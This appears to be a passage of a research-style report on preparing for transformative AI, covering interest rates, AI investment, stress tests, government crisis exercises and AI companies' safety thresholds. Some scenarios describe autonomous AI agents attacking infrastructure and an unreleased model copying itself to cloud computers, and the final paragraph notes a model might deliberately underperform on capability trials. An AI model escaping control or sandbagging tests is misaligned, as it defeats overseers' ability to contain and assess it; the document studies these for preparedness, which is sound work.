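Because share prices are ambiguous, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) recommends watching long-term real interest rates, the return on lending after inflation. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save, since an extra dollar will matter less to them then. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save. Both expectations make people less willing to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates.

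The standard formula is

real interest rate ≈ impatience + aversion to uneven consumption × growth in consumption

Impatience is the extra return people want just for waiting. The aversion term measures how strongly they prefer to spread spending evenly over the years. Chow and colleagues set impatience at 1 percent and aversion at 1. If consumption grows by 1 percent a year, the real rate is 2 percent, close to the usual level in rich countries. If AI raised growth to 30 percent a year, the rate would be 31 percent. Even with an aversion of 0.5, at the low end of the usual range, it would be 16 percent. A risk of extinction works like extra impatience, so each percentage point of annual risk adds about one point to the rate.

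Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, and long-term forecasts for 89 countries. Higher expected growth was associated with higher real interest rates. However, no country in the data was expected to grow at anything close to 30 percent.

Investors who merely consider AGI possible would raise rates much less. Suppose they see a probability *q* that growth will jump from 1 to 30 percent after five years. Under the same assumptions, the price today of a bond that pays one inflation-adjusted dollar in ten years is

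price = (1 − *q*) × e^(−0.02 × 10) + *q* × e^(−0.02 × 5 − 0.31 × 5)

| What investors expect | Real yield on a ten-year bond |
|---|---|
| No AGI | 2.0% |
| 10% chance of explosive growth after five years | 2.8% |
| 25% chance | 4.1% |
| 50% chance | 6.8% |
| 10% chance of extinction within ten years, otherwise no AGI | 3.1% |

On this theory, a real yield near 2 percent is strong evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth within a few years likely. But it is hard to tell a 10 percent chance from none, because ordinary changes in government borrowing or central bank policy can also move yields by 0.8 percentage points.

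### Why rates could stay low anyway

The simple formula leaves out uncertainty. People who don't know whether AI will make them rich or poor save more as a precaution, which lowers interest rates. With an aversion of 1, Chow and colleagues' fuller formula subtracts half the variance of growth. If AI raised expected growth to 5 percent but with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the real rate would be 1 + 5 − 4.5 = 1.5 percent, lower than without AI.

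The gains from growth may also go to people who don't set the price of safe bonds. In a model by Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AGI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. AI can shift wealth to people who own risky assets, while people who rely on wages and safe bonds expect to have less, so they save more.

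Another objection is that an extra dollar loses value only if people run out of things they badly want. If AI led to medical treatments that added decades of healthy life, people might keep saving for them however rich they became. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) likewise objects that "economic growth" covers more than one thing.

Finally, the market may be wrong. In their original post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote that low 30- to 50-year real rates could mean either that transformative AI was unlikely within that time or that markets were badly underestimating it. Traders who think the market is wrong have less reason than usual to correct it, because they would not be alive to spend their winnings from a bet on extinction.

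### How bonds reacted to new AI models

In the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examine US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. If investors took these releases as news of faster growth or greater danger, yields should have risen under the simple formula. They fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

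To see whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi drew thousands of sets of random dates from the same years and measured the yield changes around them. Changes as large as the real ones over the 15 trading days on either side of a release would appear by chance about 4 percent of the time, after adjusting for the number of bonds tested. With 30 days on either side, the figure was 13 percent, too high to rule out chance.

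They then separated the releases by how forecasters on Metaculus reacted. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 release dates when forecasters moved their predicted date for general AI earlier. Chance alone would produce such a result less than 1 percent of the time in the shorter window and 4 percent of the time in the longer one. The pattern held when any one date was removed, but removing certain pairs or trios made it statistically insignificant. The S&P 500 and the shares of the chip maker Nvidia showed no consistent reaction.

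The size of the effect is harder to believe. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, points out that, on Andrews and Farboodi's first estimates, releases in 2023 and 2024 together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, compared with an average yield of about 4.25 percent. If falling growth expectations were the reason, the 30 releases in the newer version would have cut expected consumption growth by about 1.5 points a year. It would be strange for investors to become that much more pessimistic about growth because AI was improving faster than expected.

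Several of the other explanations fit better with good news about AI. One is Maresca's. Another, discussed by Andrews and Farboodi, is a glut of savings, since rich shareholders save much of what they gain. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt and, if fully priced in, lower yields by about 0.7 points. But the cost of insuring against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

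In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, analysts at the asset manager PIMCO question the usual forecast. They conclude that AI may lower interest rates over the medium term through precautionary saving and improved expectations for public finances, even if it raises growth later.

### What interest rates can tell a planner

If investors expected inflation of about 2 percent, the average yield of 4.25 percent in 2023 and 2024 left a real return of a little over 2 percent. This is roughly what the formula gives for a world without AGI. The economist Basil Halperin, who helped develop the theory, was still discussing in March 2026 why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*).

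Low interest rates are reasonable evidence that investors did not confidently expect explosive, widely shared growth. They are much weaker evidence against AGI itself, because a highly unequal or uncertain transition could also keep rates low. Nor can a security agency use them to judge whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Low rates are therefore a poor reason to postpone a safeguard.

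A sudden rise in long-term real rates would deserve a review if inflation-linked bonds in several countries moved together and government borrowing didn't explain it. This signal would be far harder to manipulate than the price in a little-traded prediction market, because the market for US government bonds is enormous. Reviewers would still have to work out whether investors expected growth, feared disaster or were worried about something unrelated.

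### What AI spending does and doesn't show

Companies' spending on data centres points to much greater confidence in AI. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

| Year | Capital spending | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
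| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026, forecast | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027, estimate | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The totals include spending abroad and some spending unrelated to AI, such as on warehouses. Even so, the 2026 figure is well above the peak of the late-1990s telecommunications boom, which was about 1.5 percent of GDP. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) puts the 2026 plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at as much as $740 billion, up from $690 billion in Wachter and Wachter's June forecast. The five companies have also committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, including leases of up to 30 years, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026).

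Sarma and colleagues treat this investment as an implicit forecast by people with money at stake, but explain that it is not independent confirmation. The companies that spend most are often the ones that predict AGI soonest, so their forecasts and budgets reinforce each other. They may also spend because they fear a competitor will reach AGI first, or because they have few other attractive uses for so much money.

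Companies may spend heavily even when success is unlikely. A company that sees a 10 percent chance of a $2 trillion prize can reasonably spend up to $200 billion pursuing it. Such spending is evidence that executives believe the prize is possible, but tests are needed to show whether the technology works.

Wachter and Wachter ask what would have to happen for the investment to pay off. They assume that companies expect at least to break even on the last dollar they invest, which implies that productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold. That jump alone would add a cumulative 5 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030. They then allow a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. In their most extreme scenario, AI adds 58 points and makes up 39 percent of the economy.

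These numbers depend on the companies being right. If executives are overspending because they fear their rivals, the model's growth forecast reflects that mistake. Heavy spending and low interest rates can also coexist in the model. Expected long-term growth rises to about 7 percent a year, but the risk-free rate rises by only about half a percentage point because the outcome is so uncertain.

### How a stress test works

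A stress test assumes a bad event and calculates how much each party would lose. Like robust decision making, it doesn't require people to agree on the odds. Central banks and financial supervisors use stress tests to check whether banks could survive a deep recession.

An invented portfolio of $100 has $30 in AI companies, $40 in other shares and $30 in inflation-linked bonds that make a single payment in 20 years. The changes in share prices below are assumptions, while those in bond prices follow from the bonds' yield, which starts at 2 percent.

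| Assumed event | AI shares | Other shares | Bonds | Change in portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI comes early and real yields rise to 5% | +100% | −20% | −44% | +$9 |
| AGI comes early and real yields fall to 1% | +100% | −20% | +22% | +$29 |
| AI stalls and real yields fall to 1% | −60% | −20% | +22% | −$19 |
| A government blocks leading models and yields don't change | −50% | −15% | 0% | −$21 |

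The bonds soften the loss if AI stalls, but whether they help or hurt when AGI comes early depends on how interest rates would move, which is still disputed. The portfolio is also less protected against AGI than it looks. If most of the profits went to private companies whose shares the investor couldn't buy, and publicly traded AI shares didn't rise, the portfolio would lose $21 in the first event instead of gaining $9.

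Borrowing spreads the losses to people who never chose to invest in AI. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, of which lenders provide $7 billion, and the owners expect its income to repay the cost with a normal return. If AI stalls and the income is 40 percent lower than planned, the data centre is worth about $6 billion. The owners lose all $3 billion they put in, and the lenders lose $1 billion. A supervisor running this test would want to know who the lenders are, because a pension fund or an insurer might hold the loan without counting it as an AI investment.

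### Triggers for investors

For a company building data centres, the most obvious trigger compares revenue with spending. To earn 10 percent a year on $755 billion of equipment that lasts five years, such companies would need about $199 billion a year after running costs, or $123 billion if the equipment lasted ten years. An investor could review its holdings if income stayed below the required level for, say, four quarters in a row. But this trigger measures profit, which competition can keep low even while models improve.

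Financing conditions can change faster. The Next Web reports that the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, so they have to draw on savings or raise money elsewhere to cover their investments. Sarma and colleagues list tighter credit as one possible cause of another "AI winter", a long period of little progress. A sharp rise in the interest rates lenders charge data centre companies would therefore be a useful trigger for reassessment, as would the failure of a large customer. Wachter and Wachter base part of their 2027 estimate for Amazon on commitments by two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, to use its chips.

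Test results and government decisions would start different reviews:

| Observation | What the review would examine | Response a plan could prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue stays below the required path | Whether demand, prices or progress is the cause | Postpone the next stage of construction |
| Lenders charge much more or refuse to renew loans | Which companies need new money soon | Reduce borrowing before the loans fall due |
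| AI reliably completes month-long projects in independent tests | Which companies sell work that AI could now do | Revalue those companies and rerun the stress test |
| A government restricts models or chips | Who bears the loss under existing contracts | Use exit clauses or move the equipment to permitted work |

The timing rule for safeguards also applies to investors, because they have lead times too. A fund can sell listed shares in a day, though at a poor price if everyone else is selling, but it may need years to leave a private company or a 30-year lease. Investors in such assets need to write the trigger into the contract before they commit the money. For example, a lender could fund a data centre in stages, releasing each later payment only when customers have signed up for the previous stage.

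### Why one investor's hedge is not enough

Sarma and colleagues have good reason to care more about diversity across the whole investment system than about one portfolio's hedge, because a hedge usually passes a loss to someone else. If a pension fund pays a bank to insure its AI shares and the shares collapse, the bank has to cover the loss. If hundreds of funds have bought the same protection from a few banks, the banks may be unable to pay.

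Investors can also undermine each other's plans by choosing the same triggers. A fund that sells when AI shares fall by 20 percent can limit its own losses, but if most funds follow that rule, their sales push the price down further and set off more sales. No single fund can predict or prevent this, because it doesn't know what the others hold. Supervisors can collect data on those holdings, including private loans to data centres, and run one stress test across banks, insurers and funds.

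Diversity also affects what happens to AI research after a stall. Some researchers expect AGI to require designs quite different from today's language models. If nearly all the money has gone into chips and buildings suited to the current approach, its failure could leave investors unwilling to fund the alternatives when they were most needed. Public research funders and long-term investors could fund some of them in the meantime, but a fund that did so alone would bear the whole cost of research that benefits everyone.

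## Crisis exercises and audits of government readiness

The timing rule for safeguards needs a lead time, and the worked example assumed four months to decide and ten to build. A government can learn more about its real lead times by rehearsing a crisis with the people who would have to manage it. It can also audit its powers and staff to check which would help. Both methods assess response capabilities, meaning what a government can do in a crisis, such as ordering a cloud company to switch off a customer's machines. A government with few of these could meet its reassessment trigger, hold the review and find that it had no useful response available. Neither method indicates when AGI will arrive.

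### How a "Day After" exercise runs

RAND calls its series of AGI exercises Infinite Potential and bases it on an older format named "Day After". It had earlier used exercises to study attacks on the information systems behind electricity, payments and air traffic, the subject of RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. The AGI version, as Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, brings together ten to 16 players. They usually act as the senior officials who advise the US president in a national security crisis. They need no preparation, and the exercise takes two hours:

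1. An expert briefs the players on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future. The rest of the world is much as it is today, and important facts are missing.
2. A facilitator, playing the national security advisor, leads a discussion of aims and options, and the players recommend a response to the president.
3. The expert returns with more news, usually bad, and the players decide again.
4. The facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first decision. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

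Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs. They list the judgments that decisions depended on, the response capabilities that players wanted, and the playbooks (written plans for a particular task, such as warning the public) that players requested.

Because the exercises are short, RAND can repeat a scenario with many different groups. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 exercises on nine scenarios around the time the first results appeared in October 2025. The exercises had taken more than 1,400 hours of players' time, which works out to about 13 players per exercise. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

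Smith and colleagues expect the United States to make most of its AGI policy in response to incidents, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for the country to rely mainly on rules made in advance. If they are right, the quality of that policy will depend heavily on what officials can do in the first days of a crisis.

### A cyberattack with no known culprit

In four exercises that began in spring 2025, the players faced a huge cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power. In the scenario, 26 people were dead in Los Angeles, other countries had reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible.

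The players soon found that the most effective responses ruled each other out. If China had launched the attack, they would consider it an act of war and want to deter a Chinese move elsewhere, such as against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they would want a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system had acted on its own, they would need China's help within days to lock down networks. A government would struggle to mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for close technical cooperation.

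Players in every group therefore wanted a way to trace such attacks quickly. They also looked for steps that would be right whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots.

Every group also considered switching off vulnerable machines, but none was sure that the government could do it. The players did not know which systems were most at risk. They used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which was too general to show them what to switch off. Private companies own and run many of these systems, and some of the manufacturers are abroad. An attacker who controls a machine may also block a shutdown command, so some players wanted physical switches. Two groups discussed the drawbacks of building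 shutdown switches into so many products, including the risks to security and civil rights.

The second half of the exercise was set a week later. The players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking control of factories. The agents' motives were unknown. Many players thought an effective response might now be nearly impossible. They discussed counterattacks ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Every group wanted to work with China and wished the two governments had set up a private channel for this beforehand.

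One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks that any joint response would need. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment the country needed for its recovery.

### Similar gaps in other exercises

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games about a Chinese influence campaign that exploited Americans' anger over AI and lost jobs, then escalated to attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence and sabotage apart in time to respond. State and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies. RAND recommends naming a clear lead for campaigns that cross jurisdictions.

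*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced a scenario where criminals used a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national emergency, so they spent time debating whether they were in a crisis instead of responding. They had no independent means of testing the model and had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. Their government had also backed and funded the developer, so acting against it would have meant admitting a failure.

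Later in the exercise, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and was free to download. Pressuring the first developer could no longer solve the problem. The players wanted help from other countries, but international negotiations were too slow.

Unclear thresholds also troubled the 119 participants in the ten exercises described in Shenk, Chessen and colleagues' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026). In the scenario, someone accidentally released an AI-generated virus, and several states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. The players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, because doctors need to detect an outbreak early whether or not AI designed the virus.

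Predd and colleagues ran six exercises before OpenAI's president declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached AGI. The main gap they found was in channels to AI companies. In their scenario, an American company made a similar claim and asked Washington for support. The players could not tell whether the claim was true and had no framework for dealing with the company. They wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly and to agree on terms of cooperation beforehand.

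### Canada's five futures

A workshop in Ottawa on March 26, 2025 covered several possible futures instead of a single emergency. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, hosted it with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part.

*AI National Security Scenarios* describes how the organisers, Cass-Beggs and da Mota, combined five speeds of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers to produce 30 futures for 2030. They then chose five that would bring out neglected dangers. These range in severity from a future in which AI stops improving but continues to spread to one in which nobody can control an AI system far more capable than people. The group that discussed the mildest future still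 expected the spread of existing AI to transform national security, so a large part of a contingency plan would be useful even if AGI never came.

The workshop report divides possible policies into robust "no regrets" measures and "necessary bets", which matter most in one of the futures. The no-regrets measures include incident monitoring, protocols for a coordinated emergency response, and stores of knowledge that would survive an internet shutdown. The necessary bets include emergency switches for superintelligent systems and ways to keep the government running without computers. Unlike timeline-contingent measures, necessary bets depend on what kind of future arrives as well as when.

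Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments may have to implement both kinds of policy as soon as possible, since the necessary bets could take too long to prepare later. But a government can't implement every bet they list, because one removes regulatory obstacles so that companies adopt AI faster, while another sets international limits on how much of society AI may automate. A government could still draft the laws for both and wait for evidence before choosing between them.

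### What an exercise can establish

RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) gives the economist Thomas Schelling's classic argument for exercises, which is that people, however intelligent, cannot list the things that have not occurred to them. For example, only one of the four Robot Insurgency groups raised the compromised telephone network. If each group has a one in four chance of noticing a certain gap, a single exercise will probably miss it, while four exercises have a 68 percent chance of finding it and ten have a 94 percent chance.

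An exercise can also expose a gap in a plan. If experienced officials can't say who may order a cloud company to disconnect a customer, either nobody has that power or the people who would need it don't know who does. The government has to fix either problem, but the remedies differ, so lawyers should check which it is before anyone drafts a new law.

Like RAND's economic games, these exercises can't show how likely their scenarios are. Their design also influences the findings. The players in Robot Insurgency were almost certain to care about attribution because the scenario didn't reveal who was responsible. A more informative finding is that the possible culprits called for incompatible responses, which is a reason to prepare steps that don't depend on knowing who is to blame.

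Exercises do not reliably predict what real officials would do. Only 17 of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency were current or former government officials, and 11 of those 17 took part in the same run. In another run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. The players' decisions could not start a war or damage their careers, and they could ask for new response capabilities without paying for them. The recurring findings are also less independent than they look, because RAND or its European branch designed most of these exercises and analysed the notes.

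As Schwabe (1994) argues in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming*, gaming produces understanding but is not a method for finding solutions. Smith and colleagues plan to have new groups play the same scenario with a response capability that earlier groups lacked. If players who could trace the attack still failed to agree on a response, faster attribution would look less valuable than the first groups believed.

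### Rating response capabilities at a desk

Exercises tend to produce more requests than any budget could cover. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from defence planning to choose among them. The method is to look for response capabilities that would help in many different crises, without estimating which crisis is most likely. The paper cites British pandemic planning as an example of the danger of preparing for one likely event. Influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19.

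The method has four steps:

1. **Choose the scenarios.** Mengesha and colleagues use four classes of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each class they declare three two-way distinctions and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For cyberattacks, the distinctions are whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many people have access to the AI, and whether it acts without human approval.
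2. **List the response capabilities.** Each consists of an action and a target, such as "contain" and "computing power". The list has 65 entries.
3. **Rate each one in each scenario.** Raters answer three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates, and give two scores from 1 to 3.
4. **Apply a decision rule.** The rule expresses what a government cares about most, such as avoiding harm to bystanders or surviving the worst case.

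Stating the distinctions beforehand makes it harder to fill the scenario list with whatever threat is in the news. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that the United States once used for national emergency planning involved terrorism, which skewed the list of response capabilities drawn from them. The method lets outsiders see which classes and distinctions were chosen, though those choices can still be biased.

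| Criterion | What the rater decides |
|---|---|
| Applicable (yes or no) | Whether the scenario creates a need for the response capability |
| Deployable (yes or no) | Whether a competent government could improvise it in time |
| Necessary (yes or no) | Whether the response would fail without it |
| Effectiveness (1 to 3) | How much it would change the outcome, from hardly at all to decisively |
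| Externalities (1 to 3) | How much harm it would do, from costs to the government alone to severe or lasting harm to others |

### One rating, step by step

Mengesha and colleagues mention a scenario in which an unreleased AI model copies itself to rented cloud computers. The example below applies their procedure to an invented timeline and invented scores. The response capability is containing the computing power, which here means ordering the cloud company to disconnect the machines.

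| Time | Situation |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | A copy starts running on machines at one cloud company, and nobody knows |
| Hour 6 | The developer discovers the copy and tells the government, but the cloud company won't disconnect the machines without a legal order |
| Day 2 | All copies are still at the same company |
| Day 3 | Copies are running at companies in several countries |

The rater first finds the earliest moment at which the order would make sense. The need exists at hour 0, but the government doesn't yet know about the copy, so it has no reason to act. At hour 6 the government knows, would agree to act and could reach the machines, so the rater scores the order as if the government issued it at hour 6.

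Disconnecting the machines would end the crisis as long as all the copies are in one place, so it scores 3 for effectiveness. The order is necessary because neither the developer nor the cloud company will switch off the machines without it. Other customers, including a hospital, would lose service for a few days, so it scores 2 for externalities.

For the deployable gate, the rater considers the situation on day 2, the last moment before the order would become less effective or more harmful. A government without the legal power could not obtain it in less than two days, so the answer is no and the government has to prepare the order beforehand.

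Finally, the planner applies a decision rule. The scenario has a severity rating of 2, meaning a global catastrophe that does not threaten human survival.

| Rule | Condition | Does the order qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| No regret | Applicable, effectiveness at least 2, externalities at most 2 | Yes |
| Decisive only | Effectiveness 3, externalities at most 2 | Yes |
| Do no harm | Effectiveness at least 2, externalities 1 | No |
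| Indispensable | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2 | Yes |
| Worst case | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2, severity 3 | No |

After rating the order in every scenario, the planner calculates how often the order satisfies each rule. Keeping the scores separate is useful when they conflict. If disconnecting the machines caused lasting harm to patients, the externalities rating would rise to 3 and the order would fail the no-regret rule, but it would still be indispensable. The government would then know it needed a narrower order, perhaps one covering a single customer account.

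### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues themselves rated 13 of the 65 response capabilities, each at most twice. Twelve of the 13 generally needed advance preparation. In 62 percent of the ratings for loss of control, the highest share, the government would need the capability and could not improvise it. The share was 57 percent for concentration of power, but only 38 percent for biological attacks and 36 percent for cyberattacks, probably because health and cyber agencies already exist.

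In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were essential. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of the 12 may effectively have nothing. If each of the 12 independently had a 90 percent chance of working, the chance of all of them working would be only 28 percent. But the conclusion is probably too strong, because a partial response could still save lives or gain time, which a yes-or-no measure leaves out.

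Bringing institutions together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could therefore start on both before deciding how much risk to accept. But the rules overlap, since four of the five set the same minimum effectiveness of 2 and differ only in their other conditions. The ranking changed under the rule that requires decisive effects, where bringing institutions together qualified in only 4 percent of scenarios and containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32 percent. A government that followed only the no-regret ranking might learn to coordinate well but remain unable to shut down AI systems.

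The pilot is too small to base a budget on, and Mengesha and colleagues say they treat its rankings as tentative. A complete audit of 65 response capabilities in 28 scenarios would need 1,820 ratings, which would take a single rater about 300 hours at ten minutes each. Many ratings would still be informed guesses, because no government has tried these measures. The pilot also assumes a generally competent government, so each country would have to check its own laws, staff and equipment. For instance, a country with large data centres on its territory can cut off computing power more easily than one that rents it from abroad.

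Mengesha and colleagues' method helps a government decide what to have ready but, as they acknowledge, gives no triggers for when to start. The deployable gate can help with timing, because each "no" identifies something whose lead time an agency can estimate and put into the timing rule. Suppose a law allowing the government to disconnect machines would take 18 months to pass, and agencies would need three more months to rehearse its use. If the danger begins at a time horizon of 160 hours, as in the earlier example, work on the law should start when the horizon reaches 20 hours if it doubles every seven months, or about 4 hours if it doubles every four months.

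### What a usable government plan contains

The exercises and the pilot both support naming a lead body, and the responsible office within it, for each kind of crisis. Mengesha and colleagues consider this one of the cheapest preparations. A health ministry could lead on a pandemic and a cyber agency on hacking, but in most governments no body is obviously responsible for loss of control over an AI system. Since the cause may be unknown at first, as in Robot Insurgency, the plan also needs a body that leads until the cause is clear and a rule for handing over the lead.

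The lead body needs to know when to take charge. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. A plan could set a low threshold for calling a meeting, such as a developer's report that a model is running outside its control, and a higher one for emergency powers. Calling the meeting can be automatic because an unnecessary one does little harm.

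Legal authority has to cover the specific actions officials may need to take, such as disconnecting machines, inspecting a model or requiring a company to hand over records. Lawyers can draft the orders in advance, leaving blanks for the company and the machines. They can also settle who signs, how long an order lasts, how a company can appeal and who compensates its customers. Officials could then spend the first hours of a crisis deciding whether to use a power, because their authority to use it would already be clear.

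Technical staff are harder to prepare, because most AI specialists work for companies. In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) recommend widening the pool of AI expertise available to government. Agreements to borrow company staff would help, but the European exercises showed the danger of depending on a developer to assess its own model. A government therefore needs at least a small team of its own to question what companies tell it.

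Contact points cost little but go out of date. Mengesha and colleagues cite research by the think tank Chatham House on the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19. In each case, governments and companies built their response networks during the crisis. A contact list for AI should cover developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators, local authorities and foreign governments, including rivals. It should also include a backup means of communication in case the usual networks fail.

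For the scenario of the copied model, one page of such a plan might look like this:

| Time after the developer's call | Who acts | Action | What has to exist already |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Duty officer of the lead body | Confirms the report and calls the crisis group together | A tested contact list and a written threshold |
| 6 hours | Government technical team | Locates the machines and checks who else uses them | Staff on call and a right to see the companies' records |
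| 12 hours | A named minister | Signs the order to disconnect the machines | A law and a drafted order |
| 24 hours | Foreign ministry | Warns other governments that copies may spread | Secure channels, including one to China |
| 7 days | The same minister | Renews the order with published reasons or lets it lapse | An expiry date and a court that can hear appeals quickly |

The people who hold these posts should rehearse the plan themselves, together with the companies it depends on. A two-hour discussion is enough to find missing powers and disputed responsibilities. An unannounced test is better for measuring how long the response takes. The developer calls the duty officer on a Saturday night, and observers time each step. If the order takes four days to reach the cloud company, and copies of the model would have left the country on the third, the agency knows how much time it has to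 save and can see which step is causing the delay.

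## What AI companies did as their own thresholds came near

Governments have only rehearsed what to do when a dangerous capability appears, but AI companies have faced the situation in practice. From 2023, the leading companies published capability thresholds for their models and described the safeguards each threshold would require. By 2026 their models had reached several of these thresholds, so the companies' responses can be checked.

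### How if-then commitments were meant to work

Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and explained it a year later in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. A developer that makes such a commitment promises to delay release or further development if the required safeguards aren't ready.

Karnofsky's main example is a model that can stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The model reaches the threshold when its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only in a form that reliably prevents even determined users from getting such advice. It must also store the model so that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it.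 Karnofsky thinks this would probably mean pausing development at the first signs that the threshold was near.

He also describes a way to check the underlying worry before such a model exists. Two groups of volunteers would attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, and one group could consult a human expert, playing the part of a future AI, by text chat. If the expert hardly helped, the threshold would probably be in the wrong place. If the expert helped a great deal, testers could use the transcripts to identify the steps where the help mattered and turn those into questions for real models.

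Karnofsky saw voluntary commitments partly as a trial run for regulation. Companies would learn which tests and safeguards were practical, and regulators could later require them. On this view, regulators can still learn from a commitment that fails.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The original policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL), loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more.

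The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a lead time, which Anthropic called a buffer. Tests were supposed to give warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the threshold. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, an example rate from the policy's 2026 version, the buffer gives about ten months of warning (log 6 ÷ log 9 ≈ 0.82 years).

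Anthropic dropped the buffer after one year, in version 2.0 of its policy (October 2024). In a review recorded in the policy's public log, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, because its methods could not predict capabilities that precisely. Version 2.0 also doubled the interval between full rounds of testing to six months, after one round had finished three days late. Anthropic disclosed four such lapses, all of which it considered minor, and in three cases it changed or clarified the rule. The reasons were sensible, since rushed tests are worse, but the company gave up its ten months of warning without setting another figure.

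The policy's first serious test came in May 2025, when Anthropic could not show that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold. The safeguards included filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model.

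*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collected the results of Anthropic's trials with experts. Opus 4 raised participants' scores 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97-fold, just below the twofold increase that Anthropic had set in advance as a signal. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals for them, so the rise and the fall could both be noise. A model that recognised the trial might also have deliberately underperformed.

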